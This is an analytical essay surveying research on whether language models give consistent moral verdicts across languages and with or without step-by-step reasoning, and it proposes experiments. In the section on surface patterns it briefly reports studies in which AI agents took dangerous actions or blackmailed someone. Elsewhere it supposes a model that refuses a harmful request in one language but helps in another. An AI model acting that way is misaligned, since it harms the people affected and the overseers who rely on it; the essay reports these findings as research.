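### When a story leaves out the facts

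*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, the nine-language comparison from May 2026, describes two experiments on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. In the first, the models rated the acceptability of 24 actions from 1 to 5. Fifteen of the actions involved institutions that may or may not work properly, such as bribing an official to get a permit. The other nine were private wrongs, such as deceiving a friend.

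The experiment tested whether models treat bribery or tax evasion more leniently in the languages of countries with weak institutions, and detected no such pattern. Ratings varied between languages about as much for the institutional stories (average standard deviation 0.19 points) as for the private ones (0.20 points). Language explained less than 0.2 percent of the variation in the ratings. These results weigh against the view that language thoroughly reshapes a model's morality, although averages can hide individual reversals in judgment.

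The larger differences for ambiguous stories come from the second experiment, which added versions that hinted at an institutional problem but didn't say whether the institution had failed. Ratings of these ambiguous versions varied significantly more between languages than ratings of the private wrongs (p = 0.007). However, comparing the ambiguous and explicit versions matters most, because they describe the same situations. The study preregistered that comparison as its main test, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

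The evidence for a link to real institutions was also weak. If language carries a community's experience of corruption, languages from countries with very different institutions should produce very different ratings. Across all nine languages, the correlation was only 0.16 and not significant. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but that exclusion was chosen after the data were seen, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis for others to test. Ambiguity didn't always produce disagreement, either. Ratings of two of the ambiguous stories about favoring relatives were nearly identical in all nine languages.

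These experiments support the reply only indirectly, because a story can be ambiguous in different ways. The terminally ill mother's request is hard to judge even when we know all the facts. A bribe may be hard to judge only until we know whether the permit office ever issues permits honestly. If the ratings differ because a model assumes an honest office in Danish and a corrupt one in Hindi, the defense of its values is that it assumed different facts, rather than that the considerations are closely balanced.

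### Easy cases that move

The most troubling evidence for the reply comes from scenarios that should be easy. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) reused the scenarios from the 2023 survey and put an unrelated passage before each. A pleasant passage might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The scenario then began with the word "Later".

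The researchers measured the probability of the action that follows a moral rule, as a share of the probability of both actions. The shift of over 30 percent mentioned earlier was the average drop in this share for Llama 3.2 3B in easy scenarios after an unpleasant passage. Such a passage is irrelevant to the moral choice, since a foul smell, for example, is not a reason to ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

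Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, however, and it did worse after every kind of passage, including the pleasant ones. Even in the most affected model, an unpleasant passage lowered the probability of the right action by only a little over 10 percent compared with a neutral one. Most of Llama's decline therefore came from the presence of extra text, which suggests that the added text made the question harder for it to follow. Three of the four main models in the study had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

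The fourth, GPT-4.1, is more relevant to current systems. Unpleasant passages made it significantly less likely to choose the right action in the easy scenarios but had no significant effect in the hard ones, which is the opposite of what the reply predicts. I would not put much weight on this pattern, because a model's answers to easy questions vary so little that a tiny shift can be statistically significant.

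### Deciding in advance what is core

Labat and colleagues looked for what the stable questions had in common only after seeing the answers. This is a reasonable way to find a pattern, but it can't confirm that core commitments are stable. If we call a position core because a model's answers about it didn't change, then core commitments are stable by definition, and no result could count against the claim.

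Scenarios have to be sorted into core commitments and contested dilemmas in some other way. Scherrer and colleagues sorted theirs in advance, but they used ideas of common morality that they applied in English. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also measured uncertainty in advance, but it was the model's own, so a program that answered half of all questions from a fixed list and tossed a coin for the rest would easily pass their test, whatever was on the list.

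A better method would be to ask people in each language community to judge the cases first, and to count a verdict as core only if nearly everyone in every community shares it. This would probably exclude same-sex parenting and environmental taxes, and might leave little besides cruelty, murder, betrayal and a few other obvious wrongs. A smaller core makes the reply easier to defend but less informative about a model's values.

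### Commitments that come from training

Labat and colleagues suggest that the stable answers may come from tuning for harmlessness. Companies often instruct the people who rate models' answers to count both injury to people and damage to the environment as harm. This would explain why pollution appears beside sex discrimination in the table and family duty does not.

Other evidence also points to tuning. Moore and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models. The tuned Llama 3's inconsistency ranged from 0 on some topics to 0.45 on others, much like the human participants' did. Its base model's inconsistency stayed between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic. Tuning seems to have made the model more consistent on some topics and less consistent on others.

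Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gives to each answer, so a model that put 55 percent on "yes" every time would look perfectly consistent even though it barely favored that answer. The base model's low inconsistency scores therefore don't show that it had firmer opinions. Labat and colleagues, who counted only the most probable answer, found base models less consistent than tuned ones.

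A tuned model can also differ more across languages than its base model. On the first ten questions, the language effect was 0.38 bits for the tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B and 0.07 for its base model. The base model's answers depended much more on the order of the options, so it had few settled opinions for the language to change. In the first institutional experiment, DeepSeek V3 rated the institutional stories at 2.71 on average in English and 2.36 in Chinese, a larger gap than in the Western models. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* attributes this gap to political moderation of Chinese text. If that is right, training on sensitive topics can create differences between languages as well as remove them.

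Even if tuning explains the stable answers, they could still express values, because an attitude's origin doesn't settle whether someone holds it. Parents use rewards and scoldings to train children not to hit each other, and most of those children grow up to care about not hurting people. Whether the answers express values depends on whether tuning produced a disposition that extends to new cases or only a response to familiar phrases.

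An employee who has memorized the answers to a company's course on discrimination will reject the statement that men have more right to a job, but may see nothing wrong when a manager promotes a less qualified man because "clients are used to him". A researcher could test whether a model is like this employee by describing the promotion to it in several languages, without the words that usually signal discrimination. A model that objected in every language, and objected less when the man was better qualified, would be taking unfairness into account, while a model that objected only to the explicit statement about men and jobs would be following a rule about certain sentences.

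The institutional study found smaller differences between languages when the stories were explicit, which hints that familiar words matter. Its explanation is that openly mentioning bribery or evasion triggers the same trained response in every language. But the differences may have shrunk because the explicit stories left fewer details for the models to fill in. Testing stories that state all the facts without the charged words would help separate these explanations.

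### What easy cases can hide

A model's verdict can stay the same across languages while the judgment behind it changes a great deal. If a model condemns an obvious wrong with 99 percent probability in English and 97 percent in Chinese, its verdict is the same in both. But its log-odds fall by about 1.1, and the same drop would take a close case from 60 percent to 33 percent, reversing the verdict. The difference between the two languages could therefore be as large in the easy case as in the hard one, even though only the hard case's verdict changes.

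The survey results may contain an example. On the statement about men and jobs, the models' answers varied by 0.32 bits on average, and language accounted for 0.12 bits, or 38 percent. On the statement that work should always come first, the answers varied by 1.34 bits, and language accounted for 0.39 bits, or 29 percent. Answers about men and jobs were much more stable overall, but language accounted for at least as large a share of their variation.

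For many practical purposes this doesn't matter, since people who ask whether women deserve jobs will get the same answer in Czech and Portuguese. It matters more for knowing whether the model gives a consideration the same weight in both languages. A researcher could test this by adding opposing reasons until the verdict changes. If a model allows a lie to a friend in English only when it would save a life, but allows it in Hindi to avoid an awkward conversation, its opposition to lying is much weaker in Hindi, even if it condemns a pointless lie in both.

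We would also expect surface pattern matching to produce stable verdicts in easy cases, because writing in every language condemns murder. So the reply can show that a model's commitments are firm without explaining why.

### What would refute the reply

Safety behavior is an obvious place to look for evidence against stable core values. If a model refused to help someone hurt a child when asked in English but helped when asked in another language, it would be hard to argue that the model had them. Poor comprehension might explain the difference in some models, but not in one that could describe the danger accurately in both languages.

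The reply would be false if verdicts flipped as often in core cases as in contested ones. It would also be in doubt if a fluent model reliably reversed even a few core verdicts with the facts and setting fixed, however much more often contested verdicts flipped. One stray answer in a hundred wouldn't be enough, because chance could produce it.

Translating the scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues sorted in 2023 would be a good start. Native speakers could remove any that aren't obvious in their communities, and the models could answer each remaining one many times in every language. With 687 easy scenarios to begin with, even a true reversal rate of 1 percent would produce about seven cases to examine.

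## Whether step-by-step reasoning reduces the inconsistency

Some of the studies that found differences between languages did not let the models reason before answering. Jin and colleagues had models complete the phrase "it should save", and Labat and colleagues recorded the most probable label. A person who has to answer a hard question at once may also say whatever comes to mind first. Another possible reply to the translation argument is therefore that a model's quick answers reflect habits of wording, which vary by language, while its reasoned answers reflect its commitments. If so, its verdicts in different languages should agree more often when it reasons first.

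A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step before it answers. Each word a model produces depends on all the text before it, including its own, so after a chain of thought the verdict can depend on that reasoning as well as on the story. Many recent models write one without being asked, and users can often switch this on or off.

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which models answer the same moral questions in several languages, both with and without written reasoning. The reply that reasoning reduces the inconsistency is therefore a conjecture, although some related studies affect how plausible parts of it are.

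### How reasoning could bring verdicts together

Step-by-step reasoning could make a model consider the same things in every language. In the paternity story, a quick English verdict might depend mostly on the word "ultimatum" and a quick Chinese one on the mention of a grandchild. If the model first wrote down both the girlfriend's claim to fair treatment and the parents' interest in the child, it would at least start from the same considerations in both languages.

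But a model may not use every moral idea it picks. In *MET*, the model first picks the moral ideas most relevant to a case, such as rights or the balance of harms and benefits, from a set of 37, and then reasons from them. Annotators checked 20 cases in each of three languages and found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, used 52 percent of the ideas it had picked in English, 42 percent in Hindi and 32 percent in Chinese. One English case was about whether to punish a fire chief over wood his off-duty firefighters had cut. The model picked ten ideas but mentioned only two, both supporting upholding ethical standards, and gave too little weight to the argument for forgiving an honest misunderstanding.

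Farid and colleagues found that models' reasoning was considerably more alike across languages than their judgments were, so similar reasoning doesn't guarantee similar verdicts. Utilitarian reasoning, which favors whatever does the most good overall, was the most common kind in five of the six languages.

The model might also do its moral thinking in English whatever the language of the question, perhaps by restating the story in English and judging that version. Some models already seem to do something like this. Unless the researchers forced it to, Qwen3-4B almost never reasoned in the user's language, except in Chinese. Forcing it lowered its score on moral questions by about 2 points out of 100 on average.

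*MET* describes how researchers working on mathematics and coding have tried to make models' reasoning in other languages resemble their reasoning in English. That is sensible for arithmetic, where the right answer is the same in every language. If it worked for moral questions, it would make verdicts more uniform too, but *MET* argues against using it there because cultures may weigh a case differently.

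Finally, reasoning could reduce chance variation. The effect is clearest when a model reasons through a question several times and gives the most common verdict. The table shows how often the English and Chinese verdicts would differ for three invented models.

| Chance of "wrong" in English and Chinese, % | Flip rate with one answer, % | Majority of 5 answers, % | Majority of 15 answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
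| 70 and 70 | 42 | 27 | 10 |
| 70 and 60 | 46 | 38 | 24 |
| 70 and 30 | 58 | 73 | 90 |

Taking a majority makes the verdicts agree more often when the model leans the same way in both languages. When it leans in opposite directions, as in the last row, taking a majority makes them differ more often, because it removes agreements that happened by chance. So reducing noise can't support the claim that the model holds the same view in both languages if its leanings are opposed.

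A single chain of thought may not reduce noise, since each step gives the model another chance to diverge. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) measured how often each of two models repeated its answers when asked the same questions about medical images three times. Turning reasoning on lowered the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 8.8 percent and that of Seed1.5-VL by 0.84 percent. Results on medical images may not carry over to moral dilemmas, but they are a reason not to assume that more reasoning makes answers more consistent.

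### The closest experiments

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models' moral verdicts with reasoning on and off, but only in English. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode. Reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5-397B.

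Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, which is the closest the experiment gets to testing translations. Across the five models, the verdicts on the two wordings matched in 48 of 50 comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and 46 of 50 with it. Reasoning did not improve consistency, but there was almost no room for improvement. A translation test might give a different result, because the models start out less consistent across languages.

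Another ten scenarios came in three versions that differed in a detail about the person involved, such as race, religion or criminal history. The verdict was not the same for all three versions in 9 of 50 comparisons without reasoning, and in 5 of 50 with it. That is mildly encouraging, since nationality or race is often as irrelevant to a case as the language of the question. But a difference of four comparisons is small, and some of the details, such as a criminal record, could reasonably affect a verdict.

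Madur also reports that reasoning brought different models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. Of the ten pairs that the five models form, an average of 5.4 agreed on these scenarios without reasoning and 6.7 agreed with it. However, we would expect some increase even if reasoning only changed verdicts at random, because these scenarios were grouped by disagreement in one set of answers, and almost any second set would contain less. On the other 79 scenarios, where the models had all agreed, reasoning led one model to disagree with the rest in four. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

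The amount of reasoning also varied between models. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, about a sentence or two, while Qwen used 2,639. We can therefore infer little from Claude's results about the effect of long reasoning. Gemini's reasoning couldn't be switched off completely, so its test compared very little reasoning with slightly more.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, varied both reasoning and language but didn't measure whether reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent across languages. Four small models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech, either directly or after giving a step-by-step justification. The study compared their answers with those of people in various countries, not with the same model's answers in another language.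 A model's German and Czech answers could be equally far from the average American's and still contradict each other.

Libovický's results show that the effect of reasoning can depend on how a researcher collects the answers. When Mistral answered the English questions many times with some randomness, reasoning brought it closer to Americans' answers, reducing the average squared difference from 0.041 to 0.022. When the software always chose the most probable next word, reasoning increased the difference from 0.094 to 0.188. A researcher who collects only one chain of thought per question could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about reasoning in general.

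*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which uses models to imitate survey respondents, tested reasoning effort and language in separate experiments, so it couldn't show whether reasoning changed the effect of language. More reasoning raised the study's main score for three models and lowered it for three others.

In its main results, *MET* scores each language separately by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. This does not measure agreement across languages, since a model can get equal scores in two languages and still answer many questions differently.

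Agreement on *MET*'s own benchmark would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers adapted its stories to each culture instead of translating them, and the model has to judge each case from a described character's perspective. A good score shows that the model can work out what someone with those values would think, not that it holds them.

*MET* also tested its method of structuring the reasoning on a translated set of moral questions with clear answers. With this method, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 65.6 to 71.4 in high-resource languages but fell from 55.2 to 54.3 in low-resource ones. Extra training raised the low-resource score to 59.5. These scores measure accuracy rather than agreement between languages, but they show that better reasoning in one language doesn't automatically carry over to another.

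### Keeping the reasoning in one language

Li and colleagues had models reason in every condition, so their study can't show whether reasoning reduces the flip rate. It does show that reasoning doesn't eliminate flips. They suggest adding a condition in which the model gives only its decision.

Their results also offer a rough test of whether moving the reasoning into English would fix the problem. On the Reddit stories, an average of 21.0 percent of verdicts changed when both the story and the reasoning switched languages, compared with 18.3 percent when only the story's language changed. Using one language for the reasoning would therefore have prevented only about an eighth of the flips. Among the six models that reliably reasoned in the language they were told to use, the average fell even less, from 19.8 to 18.3 percent.

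On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language flipped more verdicts (16.1 percent) than changing the reasoning language did (13.1 percent). This doesn't conflict with the finding that the reasoning language moves the overall condemnation rate more, because many of the flips caused by the story's language cancel out.

Some of the remaining flips may be near ties, and averaging over many answers would help with those more than English would.

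If a model became consistent by reasoning in English, this would weaken the translation argument, which depends on the verdicts differing, but it would be little evidence that the model has values. An office that translates every letter into English and gives them all to the same clerk will send consistent replies whether the clerk thinks carefully about each letter or copies phrases from a manual. Likewise, a model could give uniform verdicts because it applies one dominant set of English word associations for every user.

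A model's answers without step-by-step reasoning would still matter even if reasoning made it consistent. On a dispositional account like Schwitzgebel's, someone who says fair things after careful thought but is regularly unfair in the moment only partly values fairness. A model that is consistent only when it reasons at length would be in a similar position, especially if many people use it with reasoning switched off.

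### Changing verdicts without bringing them together

Reasoning can change a model's verdicts a lot without making them agree across languages. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 trolley problems in English. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models averaged 0.79 when they reasoned before deciding whom to save and 0.64 when they decided first and then explained.

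The researchers had another model sort the reasons into 16 types, each either consequentialist (based on outcomes) or deontological (based on duties and rules). Outcome-based reasons made up about 62 percent of those in explanations given after the decision, but about 53 percent of those in reasoning written before it. Duty-based reasons were therefore more common when the models reasoned first, though on average still a slight minority.

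Oddly, the models appealed more to duty and yet saved more people. This may be partly because Samway and colleagues count egalitarianism, the idea that every life matters equally, as duty-based. Models that often appealed to egalitarianism also tended to save the larger group, which makes sense if five equal lives count for more than one.

Step-by-step reasoning would not reduce the inconsistency if it shifted a model's answers equally in both languages. If it raised the share of cases in which a model saves the larger group from 60 to 75 percent in English and from 50 to 65 percent in Chinese, the gap would still be 10 points. The gap would narrow only if reasoning affected the two languages differently or moved both rates toward the same limit.

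On trolley problems with unequal groups, Qwen3 32B scored the maximum 1.00 with its reasoning mode on, which means it always saved the larger group. If it did the same in Chinese, its verdicts would agree perfectly, which would be decent evidence that it treats the number of lives as a reason in both languages. But the paternity story has nothing to count, so we couldn't assume that reasoning would settle it in the same way.

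### Whether the reasoning produces the verdict

The reply also assumes that a model's written reasoning shows why it reached its verdict. Samway and colleagues think this is more likely when the reasoning comes first. In their experiment, the kinds of reasons a model gave before deciding were more closely related to how often it saved the larger group than were the reasons it gave afterward. But this is a comparison between models, so it doesn't show that the reasoning caused the verdict in any particular case. The researchers also acknowledge earlier evidence that models don't always base their answers on the reasoning they write.

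Li and colleagues compared the reasoning a model wrote in English and in Chinese about the same story. The verdicts differed in 19.3 percent of all pairs, and in 14.5 percent of the quarter with the most similar reasoning. If the written reasoning fully determined the verdict and the similarity measure were accurate, the second figure should have been much lower. But the measure is crude and could easily miss a single "but" that changes the conclusion.

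The rate of mismatched verdicts fell to 2.9 percent among pairs whose reasoning and final explanations were both very similar. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning matters than it appears, because similar explanations are partly a result of matching verdicts. The prompt asked for the explanation after the verdict, and an explanation of why someone did wrong will differ from an explanation of why they didn't.

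Madur required models to name the ethical theory behind each answer. Turning reasoning on changed the theory they named in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios, and for every model it changed the theory more often than the verdict. Claude, for example, named a different theory in 9 percent of scenarios but changed its verdict in only 1 percent. Agreement between two verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the reasons for them agree. These changes don't prove that the stated theories are false, since a person can also reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

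### An experiment that would test the reply

To test the reply, researchers would need to give a model the same stories in English and Chinese and have it respond to each version with no reasoning, with reasoning in the story's language, and with reasoning in the other language. They could use 200 stories, sorted in advance into obvious and contested cases, with the usual controls for translation, setting and comprehension.

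The model should answer each story perhaps 50 times per condition, so that researchers can estimate how likely it is to condemn the act in each language. The difference between those two probabilities is the gap that reasoning would have to reduce. Different explanations predict different results:

| How reasoning might help | Reasoning in the story's language | All reasoning in English | All reasoning in Chinese |
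|---|---|---|---|
| It makes the same considerations explicit | Smaller gap | Smaller gap | Smaller gap |
| It moves the work into English | Little change | Smaller gap | Little change |
| It moves the work into any shared language | Little change | Smaller gap | Smaller gap |
| It only reduces noise | Fewer flips in some cases, but no smaller gap | Same | Same |

The experiment would work only if the model reasoned in the language it was told to use, and it might reason in English even when told to use the story's language. Repeating the experiment in Chinese and Hindi would help show whether agreement depends on English being one of the languages.

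The experiment also needs a check that models don't reason in the condition without reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which is about models that keep thinking when told not to, proposes measuring how often the space before the answer is empty and how often it contains explicit inferences. If a model wrote out its reasoning in both conditions, the experiment would find no difference even if reasoning had a large effect. An extra condition with irrelevant text of the same length before the verdict would show whether any improvement came from the reasoning itself.

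Researchers could test whether the reasoning produces the verdict by giving the model the Chinese paternity story with a translation of the reasoning it wrote for the English one, then asking for a verdict. If the model then condemned the parents, the reasoning probably made the difference, but if it still supported them, something else in the Chinese prompt probably did. Researchers could also add the detail that the parents never asked their other son's girlfriend for a test, to see whether reasoning makes the model respond to unfairness in both languages.

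The experiment's six main conditions would take 60,000 answers per model. Madur's 3,000 calls cost about $30, so at that price the experiment would cost around $600 per model, though long chains of thought would cost more.

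## Surface patterns, shared moral concepts, or several sets of values

According to step (5) of the translation argument, surface pattern matching best explains why a model gives different verdicts in different languages. Defending that claim requires comparing it with the alternatives, and at least three other explanations would also account for the differences.

### Four explanations and what they predict

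Step (5) appeals to word associations specific to each language. On this view, a model has learned that English stories containing the word "ultimatum" usually draw condemnation, and that people usually side with the elders in Chinese stories about grandchildren. The model applies no idea of fairness in either language, so nothing carries over from one to the other.

A model might instead have one set of moral concepts and apply it unevenly. It would hold the parents' unfair treatment of the girlfriend against them in both languages. But it might read one language less well, or condemn people only for worse offenses when responding in that language.

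A language model might instead have several sets of values, one for each language. It would then give equality more weight in English and family loyalty more weight in Chinese, as reliably as two people with different upbringings would differ in their priorities.

Finally, a model might treat the language of a question as a clue about who is asking and fit its verdict to that person's norms. Such adaptation doesn't require any change in values. A guest who takes her shoes off in one house and keeps them on in another can have the same respect for both hosts.

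Researchers could help to tell these explanations apart by changing the paternity story in three ways:

| Explanation | Reword the story in one language | Add a morally relevant detail | State where the family lives and who is asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | Verdicts often change | Matters only if the wording is familiar | Languages still differ |
| Shared concepts, unevenly applied | Verdicts change mainly in close cases | Pushes the same way in every language | Languages still differ |
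| Several sets of values | Verdicts stay the same | May matter much more in one language | Languages still differ |
| Adaptation to speakers | Verdicts stay the same | Effect depends on the audience's norms | Most differences disappear |

Adaptation also predicts that a model's verdicts in a language will resemble those of people who speak it. More than one explanation may be true, since a model could use the same concepts in English and Chinese but rely on word associations in Swahili.

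The word-association explanation is testable only if "pattern" has a narrow meaning, because almost anything a model does could count as matching some pattern in its training text. If a model recognizes, in any wording and any language, that one person is bearing a burden so that others can feel reassured, it is applying a moral consideration, even though this could also be called matching a pattern. Step (5) therefore has to be about patterns in wording, not in situations.

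Some evidence from within one language counts against the idea that a model has a separate set of values for each language. Each set should be stable in its own language, yet Libert and colleagues could almost completely reverse a model's choice by paraphrasing a scenario. They also cite Gausen and colleagues (2026), who found that the phrasing of a question had more effect than its language on whether a model disclosed that it was an AI. Disclosure isn't a moral verdict, but the result is a reason not to assume that language matters most. Labat and colleagues found language-specific answers on only some survey questions, which also fits poorly with a complete set of values for each language.

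Word associations explain this sensitivity more easily. Libert and colleagues mention that models became significantly more likely to take dangerous actions when researchers gave their tools more harmless-sounding names. They also mention that calling an agent "the AI system" instead of using its name affected its tendency to blackmail someone more than removing the conflict in its goals did. A model might reasonably respond to a tool's name, which gives some information about what the tool does, but the blackmail result is harder to justify.

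However, word associations don't obviously explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly stopped recommending an upgrade to an elderly customer when the price became high enough. They might still do so, because a phrase such as "half her pension" may have strong associations of its own. To test this, a researcher needs to describe the same cost in several unfamiliar ways.

### Verdicts and reasons in six languages

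Farid and colleagues examined models' verdicts, their reasons and the training text behind them. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Hindi. The models ranged from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The questions came from four collections. MoralExceptQA and ETHICS have answers from English-language sources, CMoralEval has answers from Chinese annotators, and UniMoral has separate answers from speakers of each language. The researchers machine-translated the first three into the other languages. They told the models to judge whether an action was permissible and to reason step by step in the language of the question.

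The verdicts differed considerably, and the English ones usually matched the human answers best. The exception was the Chinese collection, where Russian scored highest, at 0.51 out of 1, closely followed by English, Chinese and Spanish. English scored higher than Chinese even though the Chinese version was the original and couldn't contain translation errors.

This result counts against two of the explanations. If models had learned a separate set of values from Chinese writing, or adapted to Chinese speakers, their verdicts in Chinese should have matched those of Chinese annotators best. But no language scored above 0.51, so the models may just have found these questions hard.

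The analysis of reasons covers only one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest average score. Farid and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to estimate how much Qwen's explanations drew on each of ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism had the largest share, between 0.38 and 0.56, in every language except Hindi, where deontology led with 0.38. The share for divine command never exceeded 0.03.

An expert also scored 20 of the English and 20 of the Hindi explanations. The expert's framework scores differed from Llama's by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, so the Hindi exception is less certain than the English result.

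The similarity of the reasons is only weak evidence for shared concepts, because the same moral framework can support opposite verdicts. A model could give a utilitarian argument for siding with the girlfriend, because losing support would harm her and the baby, or with the parents, because a test would prevent years of suspicion. Tuning could also teach a model to write about benefits and harms in every language, regardless of what determines its verdicts.

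### Why little copying is weak evidence

To check whether a model copies its moral reasoning from its training text, researchers need that text, which most companies keep private. Farid and colleagues used OLMo-2-32B, whose training text is public, and OLMoTrace, a tool that finds exact matches between a model's responses and that text. They traced 26,382 responses in English and about 7,000 in the other languages.

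Only about 3.1 percent of the tokens in the English responses were part of a match with the training text, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. Most matches came from the middle of the reasoning rather than the final decision, and correct answers overlapped with the training text about as much as incorrect ones.

OLMo was therefore not repeating memorized verdicts, but it could still have relied on word associations. An email filter that has learned that "prize" and "urgent" often appear in spam can block a message that shares no sentence with its training data, without any concept of fraud. A language model could similarly judge the paternity story from words such as "ultimatum" and "pregnant", and then write an original explanation.

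More copying wouldn't prove that the model lacked values either, because people often defend a sincere moral view with a proverb or a line they once read.

The language of the matching sources is also weak evidence that the model learned its morals from different texts in each language. Among sources with a web address, about 97 percent of those for English responses were in English, 89 percent of those for Chinese responses were in Chinese, and 85 percent of those for Spanish responses were in Spanish. High percentages are to be expected, because an exact match for a Chinese sentence will nearly always be in Chinese, whatever led the model to write it. Farid and colleagues themselves warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment.

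### What agreement with human answers measures

How often a model's moral judgments match people's depends on how well it understands the text as well as on its values. Suppose a model judges 100 stories, each with two possible answers. If it understands half of them, agrees with most people about those and guesses the rest, it will match the majority answer on about 75. A model that understands every story but has unusual values, and so disagrees with most people about 25 of them, will also score 75.

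This matters most for UniMoral, where the low scores in Hindi and Arabic may reflect weak language skills or differences between the dilemmas. Farid and colleagues cite Russo and colleagues (2026), who found that models reproduce human judgments more readily when people largely agree. If the Hindi dilemmas divided people more than the English ones, a model would score lower in Hindi even if its skills and values were the same in both languages.

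A high score is ambiguous too. An anthropologist who has spent years in a village can predict what its elders will condemn without sharing their views. A model may likewise be good at predicting people's verdicts, and a score can't show whether the model would act on them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, raises the related concern that existing evaluations may not adequately assess moral reasoning.

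### Unstable links and stable priorities

Farid and colleagues also tried to measure which values influenced the verdicts. They used a dictionary that rates how strongly a word signals care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They calculated five scores for each scenario from these ratings and tested how well the scores predicted 264,897 verdicts on translated scenarios.

Higher care scores made a verdict of "permissible" more likely in four of the six languages. In English, Chinese and Russian, care and fairness counted in favor of permissibility and the other three values against it. In Spanish, by contrast, fairness counted against permissibility (−0.58) and authority in favor (+0.93), and in Hindi, loyalty counted strongly in favor (+1.15).

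The instability in these links comes from Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the stable priorities that Li and colleagues found in English and Chinese, the only languages they tested. The two studies largely agree for those two languages, and both found that care was associated with more lenient verdicts in each.

The Spanish result is hard to trust. On dilemmas from English sources, models' verdicts differed from their English ones slightly less often in Spanish than in Russian. Yet Russian had the same value pattern as English, while Spanish reversed two of the signs. If the five scores captured what determined the verdicts, we would expect Spanish verdicts to differ more often than Russian ones. Rating individual words doesn't show who was loyal to whom, or whether the loyalty was misplaced. The researchers also had to translate the dictionary from English,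 and translation errors could change the signs.

Another test used UniMoral, which includes people's answers to a questionnaire about their own values. How much respondents valued care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. Fairness predicted them in opposite directions in English and Spanish, and authority and sanctity predicted them in Russian. Farid and colleagues conclude that models' decisions have only a sparse and inconsistent relationship with the values of each language's speakers. However, there is little reason to expect a close relationship, because the models were given the dilemmas without the questionnaire answers. They had no information about whether the people who judged a particular dilemma cared more about fairness than others did.

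The stable priorities that Li and colleagues reported may also have the averaging problem that Wasson and colleagues identified. For example, Gemini's choices fit a mixture of rankings when averaged, but none of its 12 individual sets did. Because Li and colleagues estimated each model's weights from hundreds of verdicts at once, their rankings may describe what a model does on average but not how it decides any particular case.

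The similarity of the averages in English and Chinese still needs an explanation. It could come from shared moral concepts, or from separate word associations if English and Chinese writers both tend to forgive people who act out of care, which they probably do. I think shared concepts are the better explanation for the large models that Li and colleagues tested, because those models' order of priorities was similar across seven concerns, not just care. For Hindi and Arabic, the evidence is too weak to choose between the two explanations.

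### Whether verdicts match a language's speakers

Opinion surveys test adaptation more directly. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to rate 13 actions, such as getting divorced or avoiding a bus fare, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). They used items that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, kept the surveys' own wording in each language, and averaged ten answers per item.

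Each comparison with a country weighted the model's answers by the languages that the country's survey respondents had used. For Switzerland, the weights were about 70 percent German, 25 percent French and 5 percent Italian.

The model's answers varied between languages, but the languages with similar answers didn't clearly belong to the same families. Its answers matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues compare what they call WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) with the rest of the world, and sort the items into four groups:

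| Items | People's answers | GPT-4o mini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| False benefit claims, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribery | More tolerant than the model's | Almost always condemned, in every language |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Vary widely, with more acceptance in WEIRD countries | Close to WEIRD countries' answers in every language |
| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Vary widely, even among WEIRD countries | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries |
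| Political violence | Low acceptance nearly everywhere | Vary widely, often near the middle of the scale |

This is good evidence against the idea that the model adapted its verdicts to each language's speakers. Its answers varied much less than people's do across countries on abortion and divorce, but more than people's do on political violence, which people nearly everywhere reject. Adaptation would produce neither result. Political violence is the only item in the last group, though, and Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how severe an act the model takes the term to mean.

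Their account of the second group is confusing because it describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but also as close to WEIRD countries, where acceptance is higher. A model close to WEIRD countries should have been more permissive than people elsewhere. The finding that its answers varied too little doesn't depend on which description is right.

Their method may also exaggerate how much the model blurs differences between countries. English accounts for 86 percent of Kenya's score and 81 percent of Singapore's, so both will be close to Britain's whatever the model does in other languages. Mexico and Argentina get identical scores because all their respondents answered in Spanish. If Mexicans and Argentines disagree, a model whose answers depend only on language can't match both.

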